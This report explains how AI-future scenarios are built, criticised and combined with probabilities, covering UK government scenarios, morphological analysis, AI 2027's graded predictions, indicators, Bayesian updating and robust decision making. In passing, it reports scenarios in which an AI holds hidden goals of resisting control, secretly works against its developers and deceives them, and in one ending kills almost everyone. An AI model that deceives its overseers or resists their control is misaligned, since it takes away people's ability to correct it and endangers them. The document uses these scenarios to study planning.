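| Capability | AI struggles with long, open-ended tasks | AI beats experts at nearly all cognitive work | 1 | 1 |
| Distribution and access | A few companies and countries monopolise the best AI | Many compete, and everyone can afford it | 3 | 5 |
| Security | AI often evades control, and misuse is severe | AI acts as intended, and misuse does less harm | 4 | 2 |
| Adoption | Use is patchy, and AI has little autonomy | AI is everywhere and has wide autonomy | 1 | About 3 |
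| Labour displacement | AI mostly helps workers | AI mostly replaces them | 1 | 2 to 3 |
| Global cooperation | Rivalry leads to conflict | Countries agree on shared standards | 3 | About 2 |

In both scenarios, AI progress slows after 2028. But in Open Frontier, models that anyone can download nearly match the best private ones, so criminals have them too, and attackers generally outpace defenders. A minister who knew only that progress would slow still wouldn't know whether to expect a wave of AI-assisted attacks.

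In the next two scenarios, Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, AI can do most of what a remote worker does. People stay involved in most tasks in Augmented Growth, but in Transformation Economy they lose their jobs in large numbers and the profits mostly go abroad. In the last scenario, Take-Off, AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks from 2029 and has hidden goals of resisting control and gaining influence.

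The Office gives no likelihoods, and the number of scenarios doesn't imply any. Progress slows in two of the five, but that doesn't mean a 40% chance of a slowdown, because the experts who voted in 2023 were choosing a varied set. The scenarios also leave out anything the UK government might do in response, so that departments can test their own policies on them. Reading them as forecasts would mean assuming that the government does nothing in response.

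A set of scenarios like this can go out of date quickly. The 2023 scenarios weren't published until April 2025, and the Office had replaced them by June 2026. In Slow Burn, the AI systems of 2030 are still poor at producing novel insights, yet according to Todd, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics by October 2026. In mathematics, at least, the low end of the capability scale already looks too low.

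The Office also generally assumed that more capable AI would be more widely used. It acknowledged that law, culture and cost could keep adoption low even if AI were very capable, but none of its five scenarios describes that combination. Many economists expect something close to it for years after AGI arrives, so a department that used only these scenarios would not test its plans against their view.

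### Too many combinations

Six uncertainties with five levels each produce 15,625 combinations, and ten produce 9,765,625. Reviewing the larger set at one combination a minute, day and night, would take more than 18 years.

Scenario builders therefore judge whether pairs of values can occur together, instead of judging whole worlds. Ten factors form 45 pairs with 25 combinations of values each, which makes 1,125 judgements. Ruling out one combination removes one in 25 of the possible worlds, or 390,625. This technique is the core of general morphological analysis, which the Government Office for Science used in 2023.

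The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, is unusually open about how it narrowed down the factors in its scenarios. It began with 25 that could change important decisions about AI, then dropped those that were mainly causes or effects of others, such as a global economic crisis or job losses. This left nine yes-or-no questions, with 512 possible combinations of answers. The questions include whether AI can speed up AI research at least threefold and whether at least 20 countries and regions have signed a binding safety agreement.

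The Centre describes four rules for discarding combinations. One removes worlds with an escalating AI race between the US and China but no automation of AI research, on the grounds that governments wouldn't see AI as urgent enough without that automation. The four rules leave 210 worlds, which the Centre grouped into about ten stories by discussing which differences would matter to a policymaker. Most of the reduction therefore came from judgement, even though the method looks mechanical.

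The rules themselves also need checking. Another rule discards worlds where one developer is at least a year ahead of everyone, the leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one, and there is no international agreement. These conditions contradict each other if the front-runner is American, but not if it is Chinese, because an American developer that is behind is also "less than a year ahead". Taken literally, the rule removes every world in which a Chinese developer is at least a year ahead and there is no agreement.

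The Centre also left out worlds where powerful downloadable models exist but nobody misuses them on a large scale. It considered these worlds plausible but less useful for planning. Readers therefore can't assume that a scenario set leaves out only the futures its builders thought unlikely.

Some scenario builders avoid combining factors. In a study of EU competition law, Hua and Belfield had five factors that made 486 possible worlds, so they mostly assessed the law against one factor at a time. Convergence Analysis, a research group that promotes scenario planning for AI, points out that this approach can miss how factors interact. Considering timing alone, a planner might prefer AGI in 20 years to AGI in five. But if AI is easy to control, the earlier arrival might be better, because people would get the benefits sooner.

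### Starting from experts' answers

Experts can also show which combinations belong together. Suppose that 60 of 100 experts expect a slow transition to advanced AI, and 50 of those 60 also expect strong international governance. Of the 40 who expect a fast transition, only five do. Crossing the two uncertainties would give four worlds equal standing, but the answers fall mainly into two groups, slow with strong governance and fast with weak governance. (These figures are invented.)

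Kilian and colleagues did this on a much larger scale in *Examining the Differential Risk from High-level Artificial Intelligence and the Question of Control*. They chose 14 factors, among them how widely AI spreads, which region leads and how well companies coordinate on safety. The factors had 47 possible values in total, giving 15,116,544 combinations. After surveying experts on each factor, they used computer-based morphological analysis to find four scenarios that best represented clusters of the answers. They named the scenarios "balancing act", "accelerating change", "shadow intelligent networks" and "emergence".

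Convergence Analysis cautions that these scenarios can be only as accurate as the experts' forecasts. Most groups of forecasters have underestimated recent AI progress. Clustering also tends to lose unusual views, some of which a scenario set should help planners consider. If only three experts out of 100 expect a sudden breakthrough by a small company, their answers probably won't form a cluster.

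In *A Holistic Framework for Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), Ross Gruetzemacher proposed judgmental distillation mapping as a way to keep more of the detail in forecasts. The method condenses many separate forecasts into a map of possible technologies and the paths between them, with probabilities for when each might arrive. For example, a map might lead from robots that learn by watching video to household robots, and then to automated construction. A planner could see which later developments depend on the first and roughly when to expect them.

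Gruetzemacher compared this with three older mapping techniques:

| Technique | Scenarios | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario network mapping | 30 to 50 | Handles complex cases | Slow, and needs 15 to 20 experts |
| Cognitive maps | 8 to 24 | Quick to make in a workshop | Lack rigour and develop scenarios weakly |
| Fuzzy cognitive maps | 8 to 18 | Combine several people's maps, with some numbers | The numbers have limited value |
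| Judgmental distillation mapping | 6 to 30 | Gives probabilities for complex cases | Expensive, and needs varied experts |

*Forecasting AI Progress* (2020), a research agenda, suggested making such scenarios with fewer resources by analysing patterns in scientific publications and having experts adjust the results. But publications are less informative when companies keep their best work secret.

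Another kind of map shows causes instead of technologies. In *Modeling Transformative AI Risks*, Clarke and colleagues linked 26 factors that raise or lower the chance of an existential catastrophe, and gave each factor its own smaller model. A planner can change one factor, such as the quality of safety research, and follow the effect through the diagram. Convergence Analysis considers this approach fragile because so many links have to be correct from the start.

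### Writing one path forward

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, tells one story with two endings. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses AI to speed up its own research. China steals one of its models in early 2027, and by late 2027 OpenBrain's latest system is secretly working against its makers. When researchers find signs of this, a committee of company and government officials has to decide whether to slow down. In one ending they race on, and AI kills almost everyone in 2030. In the other they slow down and narrowly keep control.

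The AI 2027 team wrote its scenario one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025. When they reached an ending, they discarded the draft and started again. They tested their ideas in about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people act out the decisions of governments and companies, and got comments from more than 100 people. Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it more engaging.

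Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, describes the choices behind it in AXRP's *50* (2026), an episode of a podcast on AI risk research. For the main points, such as the date and the government's role, the team tried to use whatever they thought most likely. But always choosing the most likely event makes a story too calm. Lifland gives the example of a shock with a 3% chance of happening each month. In any given month, the shock probably won't happen, so a story written this way would never include it, even though the chance of at least one over three years is 1 − 0.97³⁶, or 67%. He thinks *AI 2027* should perhaps have included more surprises, although critics would have found each of them easy to dismiss.

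A long story is also hard to revise. The team could easily change its figures for computing power, but moving the arrival of advanced AI to 2028 or 2029 would have meant rewriting most of the text. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, moved his median date from 2027 to 2028 while they were writing it, but the team kept the story's original timeline.

### How detail misleads

Adding details to a scenario makes it easier to picture but less likely to come true. If a scenario has ten independent details and each has an 80% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. The chance is higher if the details tend to occur together, but a scenario cannot be more probable than its least probable detail. Lifland recalls that the team gave the particular goals that the AI develops in *AI 2027* perhaps a 10% or 20% chance, so the full scenario has at most a 20% chance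 by that estimate.

In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed that people often judge two things together to be more likely than one of them alone, a mistake called the conjunction fallacy. In their best-known experiment, people read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. Most of them (85% in one group of students) thought she was more likely to be a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. That is impossible, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

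Tversky and Kahneman found the same error in another experiment, where each person saw only one description. Some critics think people in the bank teller experiment took "bank teller" to mean "bank teller who isn't a feminist", which would make their answer sensible, but that explanation doesn't work here. At a conference in 1982, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 professional forecasters, many of whom had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland that year and that the United States and the Soviet Union would then suspend relations. The average estimate was 0.14% for the first and 0.47% for the second, so adding an invasion made the break in relations seem more than three times as likely. The invasion gave people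 a reason for the break, and they forgot that the break could also happen without it.

Reading several scenarios doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock described exercises in which experts thought in detail about different futures for Canada and Japan. As they imagined how each future might come about, they raised its probability without lowering the others enough, so their probabilities for mutually exclusive futures added up to well over 100%. The foxes, who usually forecast better than the hedgehogs, were more affected, presumably because they more readily see how almost anything could happen.

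*AI 2027* relies on the same psychology. Lifland says a concrete story feels more real and pressing than an abstract argument, which is one reason his team wrote the scenario. Inference Magazine's review recommends reading it both as a forecast and as speculative fiction meant to win readers over to its authors' outlook. Readers who find the story gripping should not treat that as evidence that it will happen.

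### What scenarios can do

Tetlock's results are a strong reason not to get probabilities from a scenario exercise, but most scenario builders have other aims. Convergence Analysis, for example, uses scenarios to find out which questions are worth forecasting. If a policy works in three scenarios and fails in a fourth, the planner knows to ask forecasters about whatever makes the fourth different.

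Writing a scenario also exposes assumptions that a summary can hide. *AI 2027* has no ending in which humanity needs more than a few months to make AI safe and gets them. The team tried for some time to write one, but couldn't make it seem realistic because it required too much cooperation between rival countries. A plan to "slow down if there are warning signs" leaves out details that a scenario has to supply, such as who slows down, for how long, and what China does in the meantime. The failed attempt doesn't prove that a longer pause is impossible, but it showed the team that international coordination was the part of the plan that needed the most work. They went on to write another scenario about what that coordination should look like.

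The Centre for Future Generations found a hidden assumption in a similar way. In its first drafts, it assumed that a race between state-backed AI projects would end in acute conflict. Outside experts thought the rivals might settle into a long standoff instead, so the Centre wrote both endings. A government that prepared only for war would have been unprepared for a standoff.

Scenarios can also raise possibilities that nobody would have thought to put in a survey. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story about AI. He anticipated models that reason step by step before answering, broad American controls on chip exports, and training runs costing $100 million. He got many other things wrong, and people remember the story partly because so much of it came true. But a forecasting tournament in 2021 could have tested these ideas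 only if someone had first imagined them.

### How *AI 2027* has fared

The AI Futures Project filled *AI 2027* with figures and dates so that people could check it later. The group's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) compared the actual change in each measure with the predicted change. On average, progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace. Some results from that review and from later in 2026 are below.

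| Prediction | In *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's lead over its rivals, late 2025 | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |
| Leading company's yearly revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| The same, September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion |
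| China's AI projects, mid-2026 | The state starts to merge them | No sign of this |

The last revenue figure is for Anthropic and comes from Todd. It is 71% above the prediction, so the scenario's revenue forecast was too low, even though many people considered the scenario wildly aggressive.

The 65% depends on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions were about computing power, which was mostly on pace, so the authors averaged within each category first to keep that category from dominating. A plain average of all 15 gives 75%, and the median is 84%.

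In August 2026, the AI Futures Project published a later estimate of 70% to 90%. This doesn't necessarily mean that reality was catching up, because the project had also dropped some old predictions from the calculation, including the programming score that had been so far off. The project thought the section on early 2026, about AI taking over coding, had been very accurate, and the section on China was more of a miss. Even so, the China section's estimate that Chinese models would be about six months behind was close to the actual gap of seven months.

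The authors use the pace to adjust their dates. In the story, AI goes from automating coding to superintelligence during 2027, between 21 and 33 months after publication. At 65% of the story's pace, this would happen between 32 and 51 months after publication, from late 2027 to mid-2029. This assumes that the pace stays at 65%. In February the authors expected it to fall further as growth in computing power and staff slowed. By November, after METR's findings at Anthropic, they were moving their dates earlier again.

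The grades are good for a scenario this detailed, but they cover the part that was easiest to predict. The scenario's account of 2025 and 2026 largely extends existing trends, and it warns that uncertainty grows substantially after that. The events that make the story frightening, such as the theft, the AI's deception and the committee's choice, are all set in 2027 or later, so the grades so far provide very little evidence about them.

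The authors also graded their own predictions, some of which were too vague to be proved wrong. For example, they had written that companies would update their models "frequently". One reader had taken this to mean every day or week and would have given the prediction a B. The authors admit that another passage, on how companies train models to follow written rules, was already true when they published it.

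### How readers misread it

Many readers took 2027 as the date the authors expected. It was the year they thought most likely, but their median dates for AGI were later, 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for Lifland. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander suggested treating the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario, which means about a one in five chance of things going that fast or faster. Yet the scenario itself described the speed of progress within 2027 as "roughly our median guess". Few readers could have been expected to keep track of the different status of the date, the speed and the AI's goals.

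In January 2026, several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had delayed his forecast. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists errors in their reports. The Guardian, the Independent and others compared his old most likely year with a new figure that was closer to a median, which exaggerated the change. They also attributed dates to Kokotajlo that came from Lifland's settings. Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030. A few months later, Observer (2026) was still counting down to a "prophesied" AGI moment in 2027.

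The authors are partly to blame. They put the year in the title, and they accept that they didn't display their medians prominently. They added a note about this to the scenario's opening only in November 2025. Lifland thinks the title helped to focus readers on the date at the expense of the rest of the scenario. He was also disappointed that other people wrote so few good alternative scenarios, although the team had offered prizes for them. Without alternatives of similar quality, readers were bound to see one possible future as a prediction.

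### Judging a set of scenarios

The scenarios in a useful set differ in ways that would change a decision. If a ministry would do the same thing in two of them, it should merge them and add one that would require a different response. At least one scenario should be unwelcome to the people who commissioned the work. At least one should also describe progress that slows or spreads unevenly, which may well happen but is easily left out because it makes a dull story.

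Good scenario builders explain how they chose each part of a scenario. A date might be the most likely year, a company's revenue might come from extending a trend, and a spy's method might be invented just to complete the story. Readers can then argue about the first two and ignore the third. Builders should also publish the combinations of assumptions they discarded and say whether they judged each one impossible, unlikely or not useful to them.

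A scenario's causes should be clear enough that a critic can identify the first step they reject. Someone who doubts that China would steal an American model can then rewrite the story from that point and see whether the ending changes. If it doesn't, the theft was incidental, and the discussion should focus on what determines the ending.

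## Joining scenarios to probabilities and acting on the result

A minister preparing for transformative AI needs both scenarios and probabilities that match them. The minister can't decide how much to spend preparing for each scenario without knowing how likely it is. A minister who knows only that transformative AI has a 20% chance of arriving within five years can judge roughly how large the budget should be, but not what to buy with it.

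### The two families compared

| | Aggregative methods | Scenario methods |
|---|---|---|
| What goes in | Models, base rates and people's forecasts, with weights | Uncertainties, and ideas about how they interact |
| What comes out | One probability or distribution | Several worked-out futures |
| How to check it | Score it when the events resolve | See whether the parts fit together and whether the set changed anyone's plans |
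| How it fails | Shared errors, double counting, outcomes nobody modelled | Vivid details seem likely, or the set is too wide to act on |
| Decisions it serves | How much to spend or insure, and by when | What to prepare for, who must act, and where a plan might break |

*A Better Crystal Ball* (Scoblic and Tetlock, 2020) describes how calculation without imagination went badly wrong at RAND after the Second World War. In RAND's first attempt to model a nuclear strategy, the analysts left out so many variables that the resulting strategy was to send ageing turboprop bombers with no bombs, only to overwhelm Soviet air defences. The United States lacked the fissile material to arm the bombers, and the calculation left out the pilots' lives. Herman Kahn, a physicist at RAND, turned to scenarios instead, hoping they would give planners "ersatz experience" of a kind of war nobody had fought.

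Scenarios can fail in the opposite way. In 2020 RAND published a study of Chinese strategy with four scenarios for China in 2050: triumphant, ascendant, stagnant and imploding. These cover almost everything from dominance to collapse, so a planner who gives all four equal weight has learned little about what to do.

A single probability is useful for setting a budget, since every budget implies one. A 2% chance and a 40% chance of the same disaster justify very different spending, and narrative detail can't show which is right. But the number alone doesn't show the reasons behind it, and those affect what to fund. Two people might both say 30%, one because she expects a sudden breakthrough in automated research and the other because he expects today's systems to spread steadily through offices. She would want better security at AI companies, while he would want retraining schemes.

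Scenarios keep those reasons and can include events that no model covers. However, Scoblic and Tetlock note that forecasters complain of a lack of consistent evidence that scenario planning helps. Forecasters have better evidence for their own methods, but mostly for short-range forecasts. Scoblic and Tetlock acknowledge that even the best forecasters' accuracy declines towards guesswork for events three to five years away. Since neither approach has proved itself over the periods that matter most for AI, it makes sense to use both for large decisions and to examine any conflict between them closely.

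### Putting probabilities on scenarios

Probabilities for a set of scenarios add up to 100% only if exactly one scenario can turn out to be right. Most scenario sets don't meet that condition at first, but a planner can usually fix this:

1. **Widen each story into a class of futures.** A detailed story is almost certain to be wrong somewhere. Give the probability to a broad description, such as "AI automates most AI research before 2030", and treat the story as one example of it.
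2. **Set boundaries that don't overlap.** For example, progress could count as slow if the longest task AI can reliably complete in 2030 takes a person less than a week, moderate if it takes between a week and six months, and rapid if it takes longer.
3. **Add "something else".** The boundaries above cover every possible length of task, but a scenario usually describes several things at once. AI might become superb at software while robots hardly improve, or a war might stop chip production.
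4. **Assign all the probabilities together.** This helps to avoid totals above 100%, like those that Tetlock's experts gave.
5. **Forecast the outcome within each scenario.** The average of these forecasts, weighted by the scenarios' probabilities, should match the forecast you would have given without any scenarios.

A survey can avoid a fourth category by asking which scenario will match reality best, as the Forecasting Research Institute does with its LEAP panel. A reader of *Introducing LEAP* pointed out that the answers are not the probabilities of the scenarios themselves. A scenario can be the best match even if half its details are wrong, so the probability that everything in it happens is lower, often much lower.

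### Growth under three speeds of progress

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) used this approach in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* to connect AI progress to the economy. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average, which probably helps explain why only about 3% of the experts they contacted finished it.

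Participants gave probabilities for three scenarios of what AI could do by the end of 2030 as cheaply and reliably as people can today. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all of those that take five days. In the rapid scenario, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. All three scenarios describe capability, so adoption could lag.

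The average economist gave 39% to slow progress, 47% to moderate and 14% to rapid. Participants also forecast the American economy's growth, first on their overall view and then assuming each scenario. These are the median forecasts of average yearly growth:

| Group | Moderate or rapid progress | 2025–2029, overall | 2025–2029, if rapid | 2045–2049, overall | 2045–2049, if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
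| Economists | 61% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 62% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 55% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 59% | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The economists' forecasts for the late 2020s pass the check in step 5. Their medians were 2.0% growth under slow progress, 2.6% under moderate and 3.3% under rapid, and the weighted average is

0.386 × 2.0% + 0.474 × 2.6% + 0.140 × 3.3% = 2.5%

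which equals their overall forecast. (Medians don't have to average out this neatly.) Individuals were less consistent. For between 11% and 21% of economists, depending on the question, the overall range was too narrow to contain what they expected under rapid progress, given how likely they thought it was. Someone who gives rapid progress a 50% chance and thinks growth could then be anywhere from 1% to 9% can't also be nearly sure of growth between 2% and 3%.

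Even with rapid progress, then, growth would be similar to that in the years after the Second World War, far below the 30% a year in some models of explosive growth. The economists expected adoption to be slow, as it was with electricity, and shortages of energy and chips to hold AI back. Participants with the highest growth forecasts expected scientific breakthroughs to outweigh these obstacles, according to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's shorter account of the same study. A few thought that GDP, or even the United States, might no longer be a meaningful concept by then.

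Differences between scenarios can also suggest how much of a change is due to AI. Economists expected the share of adults in the labour force to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050 if AI progressed rapidly, and to 59.2% if it progressed slowly. The difference of 4.2 percentage points is about 11 million people, which Karger and colleagues round to 10 million. They warn that worlds with rapid and slow progress probably differ in other ways too, so AI may not cause the whole gap.

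### Where the disagreement lies

Karger and colleagues broke down the variation in economists' growth forecasts for the late 2020s. About 84% of it came from each economist's own uncertainty, and another 16% from disagreement about growth within the same scenario. Disagreement about which scenario will happen contributed only 0.3%.

The last figure is so small because the scenarios have little effect on the economists' growth forecasts. Their forecast under rapid progress is only about one percentage point higher than under slow or moderate progress, so an economist who gives rapid progress an extra 10 percentage points of probability should raise her growth forecast by about 0.1 points. The economists' forecasts under rapid progress differ from each other by much more than that, with the middle half running from 2.9% to 4.5%.

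This finding contradicts Tom Cunningham's 2025 argument that people disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they disagree about how fast AI will improve. But it may not apply to the people Cunningham had in mind. The "rapid" scenario covers everything from AI that barely beats most people to AI that is far beyond them, so some disagreement within it could be about capability. The survey also displayed historical growth rates prominently, which may have kept forecasts close to them. Finally, the calculation merges slow and moderate progress, though separating them, using the economists' medians, only raises the share of variation between scenarios from 5% to about 8.5%.

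LEAP provides some further support for the finding. In February 2026, its panelists gave rapid progress a higher probability than this study's participants did, but made much the same economic forecasts. This evidence suggests that a finance ministry that knew exactly how capable AI would be in 2030 would still know little about growth. It would also need to track how quickly firms adopt AI and how adoption affects productivity.

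### Forecasts that depend on a test result

A condition can also be a single test result. In a pilot published in August 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters whether AI progress would triple in speed, meaning that some two-year period before 2029 would see as much progress as the six years from 2018 to 2024. They measured progress by how much extra computing power the older algorithms would have needed to match the newer models.

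The experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. Both groups then answered again, assuming that AI had outperformed human researchers on month-long open-ended projects. The medians rose to 20.5% and 18%, so the gap shrank from 12 percentage points to 2.5, almost entirely because the superforecasters raised their estimates. But neither group would learn much from AI beating people on RE-Bench, a set of research tasks that take about a day, because many participants already expected this to happen by 2027.

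The pilot also shows the limits of agreeing on a test. Participants estimated the chance of four extreme events, including a halving or doubling of the world's energy use within a year. The experts' medians were all above 18% and the superforecasters' were all below 0.5%. Assuming that AI progress had tripled in speed raised both groups' estimates by similar multiples, but the superforecasters had started so low that the gap remained. The medians are unreliable because there were few participants and their estimates sometimes differed by several orders of magnitude. A safer conclusion is that settling a disagreement about AI research may leave the disagreement about its consequences unchanged.

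### Clusters of short-run questions

Forecasters are most accurate on precise questions about the near future, but planners mostly have vague questions about the distant future. Scoblic and Tetlock propose connecting the two kinds of question with clusters of short-run questions whose answers would show which scenario is emerging. Every question should pass the "clairvoyance test", meaning someone who could see the future could answer it without asking what it meant. "Will China threaten American interests?" fails because that person would have to ask what counts as a threat.

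For the "triumphant China" scenario, they suggested asking whether China would control the Taiwanese-held island of Itu Aba at the end of 2020, whether China's economy would grow by more than 10% in 2023, and when its state television network would have more weekly viewers in Africa than Voice of America. If all three forecasts shifted towards this scenario together, American planners might reconsider their strategy.

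Intelligence agencies have used lists of warning signs since at least the early 1960s, but clusters let planners respond before anything happens. If good forecasters raise their estimate of the chance that China takes the island from 10% to 20%, the navy can act while Taiwan still holds it. A varied cluster also protects against misjudging which events matter. In a study of nearly two million State Department cables from the 1970s, American diplomats often misjudged the historical importance of events around them.

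Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) tried a similar approach with Foretell, a forecasting site that CSET's *Future Indices* describes as a way to make big-picture scenarios easier to analyse with numbers. Tereick, in *Creating Short-term Proxies for Long-term Forecasts*, argues that short-run questions also give long-range forecasters feedback and a reason to look for information, and help organisers judge who forecasts well. These benefits depend on the short-run answers being related to the long-run ones, which nobody can confirm until the long-run questions are resolved.

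### Updating on an indicator

An indicator is an observable event or measurement, named in advance, that would shift belief between scenarios. Suppose a planner gives slow progress 40%, moderate progress 40% and rapid progress 20%. Her indicator is that, by the end of 2027, AI does as well as human experts on month-long research projects in a test run by outsiders. She estimates the chance of this under each scenario, then multiplies:

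| Scenario | Before | Chance of the indicator | Product | After seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 40% | 10% | 4% | 12.5% |
| Moderate | 40% | 30% | 12% | 37.5% |
| Rapid | 20% | 80% | 16% | 50% |

The products add up to 32%, which is her overall chance of seeing the indicator. Dividing each product by 32% gives the last column. If the deadline passes without the indicator, the probabilities become 53%, 41% and 6%. She should therefore also count its absence as evidence, which is easy to forget because nothing happens on the day.

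She can also update before 2027. If forecasters raise the chance of the indicator from 32% to 60%, her probability of rapid progress should become 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 6%, or about 32%. This assumes that the news behind the forecasters' change affects the scenarios only by making the indicator more likely.

The "something else" category matters most when an event is unlikely under every named scenario. Suppose the planner had given it 10% and scaled the others down to 36%, 36% and 18%. An event then occurs that had a 2% chance under each named scenario and perhaps a 20% chance under "something else". The probability of "something else" rises from 10% to 53%. At that point she should stop adjusting the old scenarios and write a new one. Without the extra category, the same event would have left her probabilities unchanged.

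### Choosing indicators

People who have imagined a scenario in detail tend to see too much news as evidence for it. Suppose an AI company raises a record sum of money, and someone who expects rapid progress takes this as confirmation. The chance of such a deal might be 90% under rapid progress, 85% under moderate and 80% under slow. The probability of rapid progress should rise from 20% to just 21%. Ten such deals would raise it to 36% if they were independent, but they probably come from the same investment boom and so deserve little more weight than one.

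The best protection is to write down how likely each indicator is under every scenario before looking for it, and to keep the list. The list is incomplete until it includes a result that would count against the planner's favourite scenario. Scoblic and Tetlock recommend questions that could disprove a scenario, since these are often the most informative.

Their own question about China's growth is a weak one by this standard. Growth above 10% in 2023 was unlikely even under "triumphant China", so a "no" barely changes that scenario's probability. If the chance of such growth was 5% under that scenario and 1% under the others, a "no" would lower the scenario's probability from 25% to about 24%. The RE-Bench question has the opposite fault, because people expected a "yes" whatever happened afterwards.

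Sarma and colleagues suggest indicators for AI and match each one to a question on which forecasters disagree:

| What to watch | What it bears on |
|---|---|
| Scores on reasoning tests unlike the training data | Whether current methods are enough |
| The share of AI research that AI carries out | Whether AI will speed up its own development |
| Productivity statistics, and adoption beyond first trials | How long capability takes to change the economy |
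| The cost of training runs, and the gains from spending more | Whether larger systems keep improving |
| Tests of skills relevant to national security | Whether AI can carry out dangerous operations |

These indicators can quickly stop being informative. Early in 2026, Sarma and colleagues could still name FrontierMath as a test where AI was well below expert level. By September the top score was 94%, so further progress on it can no longer distinguish between scenarios. The share of research that AI carries out stays informative for longer but is harder for outsiders to see, as METR's heavily redacted findings at Anthropic showed. It is worth using several indicators for each question and replacing any whose results everyone now expects.

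### Acting without trusting the probabilities

Some planners won't believe any of these probabilities, and critics such as Narayanan and Kapoor think governments shouldn't act on the ones for extinction. Robust decision making, which Lempert and others at RAND developed, lets people compare plans without first agreeing on probabilities. It usually goes like this:

1. List the plans, and agree how to measure success.
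2. Use a computer model to test every plan in hundreds or thousands of futures, varying the uncertain inputs.
3. Calculate each plan's regret in each future, which is how much worse it does than the best plan for that future.
4. Find what the futures where a promising plan does badly have in common.
5. Change the plan to deal with that weakness, and test it again.

In the fourth step, the analyst chooses which scenarios to describe based on how the plan fails, rather than writing scenarios first and then testing the plan on them, as in ordinary scenario planning.

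Here is a small example with three plans and three futures. The figures are invented costs in billions of dollars, including both preparation and damage, with regret in brackets:

| Plan | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 (0) | 20 (10) | 100 (80) | 80 |
| Prepare in stages | 5 (5) | 10 (0) | 40 (20) | 20 |
| Crash programme | 30 (30) | 25 (15) | 20 (0) | 30 |

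Preparing in stages has the smallest maximum regret, although it is the best plan in only one of the three futures. It does worst under rapid progress, so the next step would be to look for a way to speed it up in that case that takes few extra resources.

Even untrustworthy probabilities are still useful here. With the planner's original probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20%, the expected costs are $28 billion for waiting, $14 billion for preparing in stages and $26 billion for the crash programme. After she sees the indicator, they are about $58 billion, $24 billion and $23 billion, which makes the crash programme slightly cheaper than the staged plan. If slow and moderate progress are equally likely, this switch happens when the probability of rapid progress reaches 50%. People who disagree over whether that probability is 10% or 35% can therefore agree on the staged plan.

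Critics object, with some justification, that the choice of futures brings in probabilities implicitly. Suppose we add an extremely rapid future, in which the three plans cost $200 billion, $150 billion and $60 billion. The staged plan's largest regret rises from $20 billion to $90 billion, while the crash programme's stays at $30 billion, so the method now selects the crash programme. It does so whether the new future has a probability of 20% or one in a million. Counting how many futures a plan survives has a similar problem, since sampling an input evenly between two limits in effect treats every value between them as equally likely.

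No method can avoid this, because leaving a future out gives it a weight of zero. An analyst can, however, publish the list of futures and report how likely the decisive one would have to be to change the choice. Here, if slow and moderate progress are equally likely and ordinary rapid progress is ruled out, the extreme future would need a probability of about 18%. People can debate whether that probability is plausible more easily than they can debate a maximum regret.

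### What RAND recommends

Sarma and colleagues would start with measures that help no matter when AGI arrives. For a government, these include hiring people with technical expertise, learning to test AI systems, tracking their progress and maintaining contacts with other countries. Defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing how likely it is, and Sarma and colleagues want them to treat AI the same way.

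The usual argument for preparing early is that being unprepared would do far more harm than preparing too soon. Sarma and colleagues think this argument can be taken too far, because almost any precaution looks worthwhile when compared with a large enough catastrophe. Premature rules could favour big companies over small ones, hold back defensive uses of AI, or discourage research whose value nobody will ever be able to measure.

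Economists' forecasts of specific policies illustrate what "helps in any scenario" means. In the study by Karger and colleagues, economists expected a retraining programme to raise labour force participation in 2030 by 0.5 percentage points overall and by 1 point under rapid progress. They expected a basic income of $1,000 a month to lower it by 2 points in both cases. Participation isn't the only thing that matters, and some economists doubted that retraining could keep up if AI improved faster than people could learn.

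Other policies make sense only on some timelines, so Sarma and colleagues suggest matching each one to the kind of evidence it needs:

- **Security measures** should respond to what AI can do, before companies release it.
- **Support for research and infrastructure** should continue whatever the timeline, because stopping and restarting is expensive.
- **Help for workers** can respond to observed changes in jobs, wages and productivity.

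They also recommend setting triggers for reconsidering a plan. For example, a plan that assumes a late arrival should be reviewed if AI completes software projects of several weeks on its own or automates more than half of AI research. But they advise against triggers that change a plan automatically. AI has already passed professional exams and beaten tests meant to last for years, and no single milestone changed policy much. The right threshold is hard to choose in advance, and people dispute what it means once AI has passed it.

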